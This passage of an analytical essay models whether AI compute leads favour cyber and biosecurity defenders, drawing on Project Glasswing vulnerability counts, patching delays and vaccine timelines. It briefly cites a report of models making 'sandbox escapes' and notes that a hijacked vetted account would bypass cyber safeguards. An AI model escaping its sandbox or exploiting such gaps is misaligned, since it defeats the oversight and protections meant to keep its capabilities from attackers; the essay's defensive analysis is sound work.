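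Even perfect nesting, in which the defender finds every flaw the attacker finds, protects only computers that receive the fixes. The zero-day model stops counting a flaw as soon as the defender discovers it, but the flaw remains usable until someone repairs it. If fixes for a share $q$ of the defender's discoveries reach the target in time, an attacker who trails the defender can still use $(1-q)A$ flaws. If $A$ is 100 and $q$ is 90 per cent, the attacker can use 10 flaws, whether the defender's model is slightly better or a thousand times better. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI discovery will eventually favour defence, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 when patches are slow to reach users.

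### New flaws and diminishing returns

Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise that tools for finding software flaws will decisively favour defence only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new code introduces more. Their general model treats a conflict as a single round in which both sides apply all their investment at once. They suspected that several rounds would usually produce the same pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

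*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery as a race in time. A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits itself first and the other then responds. Here the defender commits to its testing and repair capabilities, and the attacker chooses a search effort, $a$. The attacker finds and exploits a flaw at an average rate of $ra$, where $r$ measures how productive the effort is, and the defender finds it at a rate of $m$. When both discovery times are random in this way, the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first is:

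$$\frac{ra}{ra + m}$$

When programmers keep adding flaws, the outcome again depends only on the defender's strength relative to the attacker's, measured here by search speed instead of capability. If the defender searches nine times as fast as the attacker and programmers add 50 flaws a year, the attacker finds about five of them first each year, regardless of past effort. But the defender's lead helps from the start, rather than only after a long initial period.

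The software's maker can also search new code before release, when most attackers can't see it, an advantage the formula leaves out.

The Stackelberg model separates preventing a compromise from limiting how long it lasts. If the attacker wins five races a year and the defender takes an average of a tenth of a year to repair each compromised flaw, the attacker has an average of half a usable flaw at any time. Repairing flaws twice as fast halves that average. This helps against a spy who needs months of access, but it hardly helps against an attacker who can do irreversible damage in an hour.

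Because the attacker chooses after the defender has committed, investment in defence can also deter an attack that it wouldn't always defeat. In a simplified version of the race, winning is worth $V$ to the attacker, each unit of effort costs $c$ and finds the flaw at rate $r$, and the defender finds it at rate $m$. Searching is never profitable for the attacker if $m \ge rV/c$. For example, if a successful attack is worth $1 million and each unit of effort costs $10,000 and finds the flaw at a rate of 0.1 a year, a defender who finds flaws at a rate of 10 a year, or after about five weeks on average, makes the search unprofitable. A finite lead can therefore be enough to deter a thief, but deterring an attacker who places an enormous value on success, or doesn't care about the cost, would require a much larger one.

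The remaining assumption, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, is also generous to the defender near saturation. The last flaws in a system are usually the hardest to find. Suppose instead that each unit of effort turns up a random flaw, which may be one that the searcher already knows. Then, approximately:

$$E[S] = N\left(1 - e^{-A/N}\right)e^{-D/N}$$

With 10 flaws and equal efforts, the expected number of zero-days peaks at 2.5, when each side's effort is about 7. It then falls to 2.3 at an effort of 10, 1.2 at 20 and 0.07 at 50. The number of zero-days still rises and then falls as both efforts grow, as Garfinkel and Dafoe report for diminishing returns in general, but saturation is now a limit that the defender approaches slowly. When the attacker's effort is 5, a defender with twice the attacker's effort leaves about 1.4 zero-days, compared with none in the original model.

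None of these models covers an entirely new kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative change, such as the introduction of the dreadnought battleship, and quantitative change, such as the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them. Offensive-then-defensive scaling describes only the effects of quantitative change. An AI that invents a new method of attack adds points to the attack surface, and a defender who had covered all the old points may have no defenses at the new ones.

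### Extending the conditions to pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, so applying their conditions to them is a rough extension of their analysis. Each person can be treated as a point on the attack surface, and covering that point means protecting the person, for example with clean air, a good mask or immunity.

Local defense superiority may well hold for air filtration, since someone who breathes only well-filtered air is hard to infect through the air. It doesn't hold for knowledge alone, since a vaccine design protects nobody until the doses arrive. With software, finding the flaw is often a large part of the defensive work, and the maker can copy the fix at almost no cost, whereas each person needs their own dose of a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues made an exception for biotechnology but did not explain this important difference.

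For the same reason, nesting would not help much. Even if the defender's model could identify every agent that a weaker model could help someone make, identifying them alone would not protect anyone.

Gap exploitation is easy as long as most people have no special protection. Aggregative success is more complicated, because one infected person may be enough to start an outbreak as infections multiply, but the outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The defender therefore has to protect a large share of the population, though not everyone. If it starts making masks, filters and doses only after the release, the infection will be spreading while it works to protect people.

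## Cyber intrusion: finding and fixing flaws before attackers do

A defender with more compute than the attacker can do more against cyber intrusion than against almost any other attack. Intrusion means entering a computer or network without permission, usually to steal, spy, extort or sabotage. The maker of a program can read all its code, while an attacker may see only the finished product. The maker can also search for flaws before release and drop a feature that is too hard to protect. Once the maker has properly repaired a flaw, even a far more capable attacker cannot exploit it.

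Finding a flaw protects nobody until other people act on it. An engineer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, and test that the fix doesn't break anything else. The vendor (the company or group that maintains the software) then has to release an update, or patch, and the operators who run the machines have to install it.

A better model mostly speeds up the search for flaws. Suppose finding a flaw takes 100 days, fixing it takes 14, releasing the update takes 10 and installing it takes 60. The machine is then safe after 184 days. A model that finds the flaw in one day cuts this to 85 days, and an even faster search could save at most one more day.

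### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a large experiment in this kind of defence on 7 April 2026. It withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

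One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The FFmpeg case suggests that running a weak tool many times doesn't always substitute for using a better one, so a defender whose only lead is in the number of AI copies it can run may miss flaws that a better model would find.

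The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of them, and 180 of those were serious enough that an attacker might exploit them when a user visited a malicious page. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, reported that the 271 were over ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla had released fixes for all 271 by the time it announced them.

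Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", as reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Finding them all would be the saturation that the zero-day model predicts for a defender who searches hard enough. But a large number of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws are left. Defenders can estimate the total by comparing two separate searches. If each finds 200 flaws and 50 of them are the same, each search found a quarter of the other's flaws. This suggests that each also found about a quarter of all the flaws, for a total of about 800. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as two similar AI models probably would. Better evidence of saturation would be a stronger model searching the same code and finding almost nothing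 new.

Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. The model's main contribution was therefore the amount of skilled work it did, which no human team could have matched in the time. That helps defenders who can afford to run the model, but attackers who get a similar one won't need to hire elite researchers.

Another partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team judged that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. In October, Anthropic reported a new count of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic said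 this was probably an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check the figure, because it is based on partners' reports to Anthropic, which sells the model, and most of the flaws are not public.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Commenting on the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. If he is right about other models, attackers could already find many of the same flaws, and restricting one model would give defenders less of a head start. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* noted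 that OpenAI's already publicly available GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos Preview on most of the tests Anthropic cited.

### Who gets the strongest models

OpenAI has taken a similar approach to Anthropic's. It gave vetted defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, and later restricted access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading developers as converging on selective access, a strategy that lets them help decide which defenders get the best tools. The two companies began with different emphases. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI argued for broader distribution with graduated safeguards.

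By October, Anthropic also had tiered safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program has one tier for defensive work, another that adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, and a third with the fewest safeguards for a limited set of organisations. The Hacker News reported a test of the first two tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, using 50 cyber tasks. For users outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks in the defensive tier and none in the second tier, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

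The test suggests that the safeguards can separate ordinary users from vetted ones. It also shows that this protection depends heavily on the vetting, since an attacker who took over a second-tier customer's account would have a model as capable at these tasks as one without safeguards.

Restricted access preserves a lead only until someone else builds or publishes a similar model. When Mythos Preview came out, Logan Graham of Anthropic said the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. The time open-weight models take to catch up suggests the low end of his range was the better guess.

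The leaders have continued to improve. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Defenders with access to the newest model can therefore expect to keep finding flaws that attackers' models miss, but they may not repair those flaws before the attackers' models improve.

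### Catching an intruder inside the network

A defender who has missed a flaw may still stop an attacker who uses it. Most intrusions take several steps. The intruder has to get into one machine, learn the network's layout, obtain passwords, move to more valuable machines, and copy or destroy something. Each step may leave traces the defender can notice.

AI models have become good at the attacker's side of this work. In May, Anthropic reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, including the 32-step one, from start to finish. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the result shows what the model can do in an unmonitored network, which many small organisations have. It is weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

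A simple calculation shows how much a watchful defender could change. Suppose that the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in time to expel the intruder, and that these chances are independent. The chance of stopping the attack before it finishes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

If the attacker adopts a stealthier AI that lowers the chance of detection to 1 per cent per step, the defender stops about 28 per cent of attacks. If the defender improves its AI to detect 10 per cent of steps, it stops about 97 per cent. Both sides can keep adapting, so the success of live detection depends on their relative capability, as long as somebody at the target is running the detection system.

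Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage over intruders. Detection is still unreliable because malicious traffic can look much like normal traffic and there is so much data to check. But a defender who invests enough can observe its whole network and change the network's rules at any time, while an intruder has to achieve something without being detected.

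Defenders can also slow intruders down. In an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argues that this ability could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. For example, a company might require a second form of identification before anyone can enter a sensitive part of its network. If a human must approve the request, an attacker's AI has to wait, even if it works a thousand times faster than a person.

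Lohn says this advantage depends on AI doing the defensive tasks reliably and on defenders keeping up with the faster discovery of flaws and tactics. Speed may also work against defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, predicts that future AI systems could carry out whole attacks without human involvement. A defence that waits for a person to read an alert might then respond after the data has been stolen. But if an AI responds by itself, a false alarm could make it shut down the systems it protects, such as a hospital's. CNAS thinks unreliable AI is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, particularly attackers who don't mind collateral damage.

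Some evidence of success comes from outside simulations. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case, and the bank belonged to the small group with access to the model.

### Discovery has outpaced repair

Outside the large companies, flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic (2026) tracks its search of open-source software on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of flaws reported and the number patched for 22 May, and The Decoder gives the same two figures for 2 November.

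| Open-source flaws, cumulative | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without one tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some delay is normal because finders conventionally give vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some reports are wrong or duplicate others, and need no patch. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by timing alone.

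The bottleneck is human work. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without that check, and it had confirmed more flaws than it had found time to report. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that maintainers can't simply hurry, because a badly tested patch can break the systems it is meant to protect. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports. AI can write patches too, but The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

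Repair goes faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for checking one's own software, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By November, open-source maintainers had produced less than a third as many patches from reports by more powerful models. The flaws may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that controlling the code matters more for repair than having a better model. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

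VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written by the company's researcher Patrick Garrity, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It isn't clear why the two figures differ so much. Between early September and early November, the number of findings rose by almost 12,000 and the number marked as fixed by 15. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the count from the ledger.

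Garrity also questions how many of the findings matter. Anthropic's reviewers judge 94 per cent of the findings they examine to be real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports through a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's reviewers count a flaw as real even when the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Curl is also only one project, so the sample is small.

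Garrity traced 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the low rate could also be the result of successful defence, since vendors usually publish a flaw after they have fixed it, and so defenders acted first on many of the flaws listed. Attackers may also have exploited flaws without anyone noticing. The count is reassuring about the listed flaws, but it is weak evidence about the thousands that maintainers have yet to patch.

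The duplicates in the ledger may be more informative. It listed two in September and more than 1,600 by November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. If this explains most of the duplicates, separate searches find many of the same flaws. That overlap helps a defender with a lead, because its discoveries will include many of the attacker's. It also makes delay more dangerous, because if another defender can rediscover a flaw within months, an attacker probably can too.

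### Machines that the fix doesn't reach

A patch protects only the machines whose operators install it. Suppose that a program running on a million machines has a flaw that only the defender's model can find, and that attackers will have an equally good model in six months. The vendor releases a fix immediately, and operators install it on 90 per cent of the machines before the attackers catch up. The defender's lead has then protected 900,000 machines, but the other 100,000 are still open to any attacker who becomes able to find the flaw.

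How much a longer lead would help depends on why those machines are still exposed. Suppose that 40,000 of the million never receive updates, perhaps because nobody remembers that they exist. The operators of the other 960,000 install the fix gradually, so that half of the remaining machines receive it every month and a half. After a head start of $t$ months, the number still exposed is:

$$40{,}000 + 960{,}000 \times 2^{-t/1.5}$$

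| Head start | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 3 months | 280,000 |
| 6 months | 100,000 |
| 12 months | about 44,000 |
| 24 months | about 40,000 |

Extending the head start from six to twelve months removes more than half of the remaining exposure. Operators could get the same result with the original head start by installing updates twice as fast. Neither change helps the last 40,000 machines, so for their owners, an intrusion through this flaw is an absolute-capability attack.

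The share of exposed organisations can be much larger than the share of exposed machines. If a company has 20 machines and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a security update, the chance that at least one misses it is about 88 per cent. An intruder may need only one unpatched machine to enter the network.

Murphy and Stone examine a similar case in detail, the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. On 6 March, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed an old application. On 13 May, attackers whom the US government identified as working for the Chinese state began exploiting the flaw. They took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax didn't notice the attack until the end of July. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated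 patching and a proper inventory of machines.

The same year, the WannaCry ransomware spread through hundreds of thousands of computers by using a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

Publishing a patch can make an unpatched machine easier to attack. Finding an unknown flaw may take a frontier model, but the patch and its description show an attacker where to look. One researcher used GPT-4 to compare the old and new versions of a program and build a working attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the code's change history to exploit several serious flaws within hours. Both models were far below the frontier of 2026. Attacking an unpatched machine therefore takes less capability once the fix is out, and attackers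 may not need the six months that the example above allowed them. Vendors still have to publish fixes, but a faster search for flaws makes it more important to install them quickly.

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install security updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

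This neglect has been partly rational. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small firm could expect them to ignore it. If breaking into such a firm would earn a criminal $5,000 but takes $20,000 worth of expert labour, the criminal won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the law's deterrent effect.

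Some owners couldn't patch in time even if they wanted to. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers installed it quickly. But many industrial controllers and network devices also contained OpenSSL, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Devices whose manufacturers had gone out of business never got the fix.

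Better defensive AI could help trailing-edge organisations if it reached them. An AI that keeps an accurate inventory of machines might have found Equifax's forgotten application. Firms also benefit when their suppliers write safer code. But every company's network is different, so fitting an AI system into one takes money and skilled staff. AI has also been worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hospital also has to supervise the new tool without interrupting care.

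*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, written before Glasswing, argued that the problem lay mostly at this last stage. Vendors fixed 96.9 per cent of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team within its deadline, so most systems were not left exposed by a lack of fixes. The Glasswing figures suggest that this is no longer true of open-source projects. Reports now arrive faster than volunteer maintainers can handle them, and users then add their own delay.

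Some protection doesn't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, which help even when a patch is late. Disconnecting an old device from the internet can also protect it. These installed defences raise the capability threshold for every attacker.

### Whether attackers have a structural advantage

Many analysts think cyberspace inherently favours attackers. CNAS gives the usual reason, that defenders have to secure a vast attack surface while attackers need to succeed only once. It says AI has so far helped defenders on balance by letting them monitor more systems and respond faster, but that this may change as the best AI becomes more expensive to run.

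Older automated security tools needed little computing power, but frontier models get much of their ability from using a lot of inference, the computation needed to run a trained model, on each problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 systems and a thorough check by a frontier model costs $1,000 per system. Checking everything costs $10 million, while an attacker can examine ten promising systems for $10,000. If the best checks become ten times as expensive, the company's bill rises to $100 million and the attacker's to $100,000. The ratio is the same, but the company may no longer be able to afford to check everything this way. It might then use a cheaper, weaker model on most systems, so the attacker could have the better AI on the systems it targets despite having far less compute overall.

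This is a serious objection to relying on a lead in total compute, but it applies less to software with many users. Mozilla can search Firefox's code once for all its users, so the cost per protected machine is tiny. A company's own software and network settings are unique, and nobody else will pay to check them. The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly, so a check that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year, but attackers will have better models by then too.

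In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Rebecca Slayton rejects the general claim that cyberspace favours attackers. She accepts that complexity helps attackers in principle, because a system with a vast number of flaws probably contains some that the defender hasn't found. But organisations can reduce this advantage by testing software before release, scanning for flaws continually and keeping machines up to date. In her view, most failures of cyber defence up to then were failures of management. She concludes that the balance between attack and defence can be assessed only for a particular operation, with a specific goal and specific adversaries.

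The Equifax case supports her diagnosis, because the fix existed and the company knew that its patching was poor. But good management is scarce, and a government can't assume that every water utility will be run as well as Google. An attack that a better-run organisation would have stopped can still harm the people who depend on a worse one.

Lohn also denies that there is one answer to whether AI will favour offense or defense in cyberspace, and emphasises the choices of the people who design, buy and use computer systems. AI could reduce the number of network connections that a defender has to monitor, for example, or replace known human weaknesses. But AI components are often vulnerable too, and a system that gathers too much information or control in one place becomes a more valuable target. If an operator removes the manual controls from a power station because an AI can run it more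 cheaply, the station will be harder to keep running during an attack.

Despite its worries, CNAS similarly concludes that neither side's advantage is predetermined, so its disagreement with Slayton and Lohn is narrower than it first appears. CNAS describes what happens when defenders have to cover everything at frontier prices, while Slayton and Lohn describe how well-run defenders can shrink that task.

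Slayton's strongest example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that physically damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. She attributes it to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the programme by less than three months. Intelligence was the major expense, because the attackers needed to know exactly how Iran's engineers ran the centrifuges, and people generally don't store such knowledge on computers.

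AI should make the programming part of such an attack much cheaper, but it can't read information that nobody has written down. A determined state may still pay for the spying needed to get that information, as Slayton warns. An intruder who only wants to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom doesn't have to pay for spying, because everything needed for the attack is already on the hospital's computers.

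## Pathogen release: why a stronger AI helps little once infections spread

Once someone releases a transmissible pathogen, infected people spread it without meaning to, so the attack needs no further skill or help from AI. A network intruder, by contrast, has to keep making good decisions until the job is done, and the defender can respond to each of them. In an outbreak, the defender has to notice it, identify the cause, find the people at risk, and get tests, medicines, masks or vaccines to them. AI can plan much of this work, but people, factories and vehicles have to carry it out.

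This difference makes pathogen release the standard example of an attack that a compute lead cannot stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures for engineered pathogens take a long time to develop, and that a self-replicating agent multiplies the damage in the meantime. Under the lead test, the attacker crosses the capability threshold by obtaining and releasing a dangerous agent, which may be hard. After the release, the defender has to contain the disease quickly, and the quality of the attacker's AI no longer matters.

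### How fast an outbreak can grow

Suppose that 100 people have caught a disease and that the total number infected doubles every five days. After $t$ days, the total is:

$$I(t) = 100 \times 2^{t/5}$$

If a release infects 100 people and the total number infected doubles every five days, about 410,000 people have caught the disease after 60 days and about 105 million after 100 days. Half of those 105 million caught it in the last five days. A defender who acts ten days sooner faces an outbreak a quarter of the size. If nobody notices the disease until 10,000 people have caught it, the defender has already lost 33 days.

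No real outbreak would grow this steadily for so long. The formula includes nothing that slows the spread, so by day 132 it gives more infections than there are people in the world. In reality, people who have recovered usually have some immunity, others stay at home, and many of an infected person's contacts have already caught the disease. COVID-19 infections doubled every few days in some cities in early 2020, but the growth slowed once people avoided each other. The formula is a poor forecast but a reasonable guide to how many infections a delay adds in the early weeks.

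### How long a vaccine takes

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published, the United Kingdom authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, the first to have succeeded in a large trial. Giving at least one dose to half the world's population took most of another year.

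Moderna's design work took less than one per cent of the 326 days, and trials took much longer. Researchers test whether a vaccine prevents a disease by giving it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then waiting until enough of them fall ill to compare the groups. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 volunteers, and its final analysis depended on 170 cases of COVID-19. A more intelligent AI would not have made those cases occur any sooner.

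Design was so quick partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. For some other viruses, design is the main obstacle. Researchers have worked on HIV for four decades without producing a vaccine, and much better AI might make a vaccine possible against a pathogen like that.

The same process played out with newer technology in a natural outbreak in 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization (WHO) received the first alert about a deadly unknown illness on 5 May, and nobody confirmed the cause for another ten days, according to Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) points to a gap in detection involving GeneXpert,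 a widely used testing system.

The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India then took a vaccine from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks (Nation Thailand, *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial*, 2026). The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, before anyone had tried the vaccine on a person (Reuters, *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, 2026). Oxford launched its safety trial 57 days after the emergency declaration (University of Oxford, 2026), and the first volunteer received a dose on 24 July (Techno-Science, *Un premier vaccin contre l’Ebola Bundibugyo entre en essai chez l’humain*, 2026). Moderna's candidate followed on 3 August (CEPI, *Ebola Bundibugyo*).

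The first people in the outbreak area did not receive the Oxford vaccine until around the end of November, more than six months after the declaration, in a trial of whether it prevents the disease. On 22 July, when the Serum Institute already had its 620,000 doses in reserve, the DRC had confirmed 2,905 cases. By 30 November, it had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

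Even doses made before the outbreak were slow to reach people. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, holds 500,000 doses of Ervebo, an approved vaccine against the better-known Ebola virus. Nobody knew whether Ervebo would work against Bundibugyo, so WHO advised using it only in approved research. That research began in the DRC in October, more than four months after the emergency declaration, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*. The longest delays came after the vaccine existed, though this is one outbreak in a region where fighting limits access to patients, and a richer country might have moved faster.

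### The most that faster work can save

Suppose that the whole response takes a time $L$, and that AI can make a share $p$ of it go $s$ times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the new response time is:

$$L\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/s} < \frac{1}{1-p}$$

If an AI does a share $p$ of the work, it can speed up the response by at most a factor of $1/(1-p)$, even if it does that share instantly. This limit is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

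The table applies this limit to a response that would otherwise take 100 days, against the disease whose infections start at 100 and double every five days.

| Share of the response that AI can speed up | Maximum speed-up | Shortest response | Infections by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 days | 105 million |
| 10% | 1.11 | 90 days | 26 million |
| 50% | 2 | 50 days | 102,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 days | 400 |

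Because the outbreak grows exponentially, responding even slightly faster prevents many infections. A response ten days sooner prevents almost 79 million. But 26 million infections with a deadly disease would still be a catastrophe, and a better model alone doesn't speed up the response.

If AI can speed up half of the response, doing that half ten times as fast cuts the response to 55 days, by which time about 205,000 people have caught the disease. Doing it a thousand times as fast cuts the response to just over 50 days and the total to about 103,000 people. This hundredfold increase in the AI's speed saves about five days, and any further increase would save less than a day.

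If the number of infections doubles every $\tau$ days, the smallest outbreak that unlimited AI could achieve is:

$$I_{\min} = 100 \times 2^{(1-p)L/\tau}$$

A pathogen release passes the lead test only if this number is tolerable. The number depends on how long the physical work takes and how fast the disease spreads, not on the attacker's AI capability.

For COVID-19, an AI that only replaced Moderna's design work would have saved at most two days. The 326-day wait for a vaccine was also much longer than the wait in the 100-day example. If infections had doubled every five days with nothing slowing them, everyone would have caught the disease by day 132, so halving the wait to 163 days would have made no difference. AI would have had to cut the wait by about 60 per cent for the vaccine to help anyone.

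The first dose in the Bundibugyo vaccine's efficacy trial was given about 28 weeks after the emergency declaration. If AI had eliminated the initial eight weeks of development, the process would still have taken about 20 weeks.

These calculations treat the response as a sequence of steps, but some steps can overlap. The Serum Institute made doses before the safety trial, at the risk of having to throw them away. Overlap shortens the response without any AI. It can also make better AI less useful, because speeding up a step saves no time if a slower step is running at the same time.

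### Five asymmetries between attack and defence

Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster compared the two sides more broadly in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND. They concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a post on Stephen Turner's blog, summarises the five asymmetries behind that conclusion:

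- Speed: pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines and treatments need discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Cost: making something dangerous is cheap compared with paying for billions of vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff, year after year.
- Threat surface: attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, as well as the time and place, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
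- Tolerance for failure: attackers can fail and try again, but a single failure by the defender could lead to a global catastrophe.
- Access to tools and knowledge: defenders have more money, better facilities and open science, while attackers have to work in secret.

Only access to tools and knowledge favours the defender, and Turner warns that this advantage could erode as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI improves.

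Counting four asymmetries that favor attackers and one that favors defenders doesn't measure how far ahead attackers are. The asymmetries also differ in how much a compute lead could help with them. Cheap attacks and repeated attempts are a problem in cybersecurity too, where a large enough lead still helps. Better AI could reduce the problem of having many possible pathogens, for example by designing vaccine candidates for many of them in advance, although people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccines. A release becomes an absolute-capability attack because of how fast the disease spreads. A compute lead does little about that speed, though it adds to the defender's existing advantage in tools and knowledge.

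The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage, but it cites only one study for this. The evidence on whether offence or defence has the advantage overall is therefore thin, and much weaker than the evidence that vaccines arrive slowly.

### Amodei's argument

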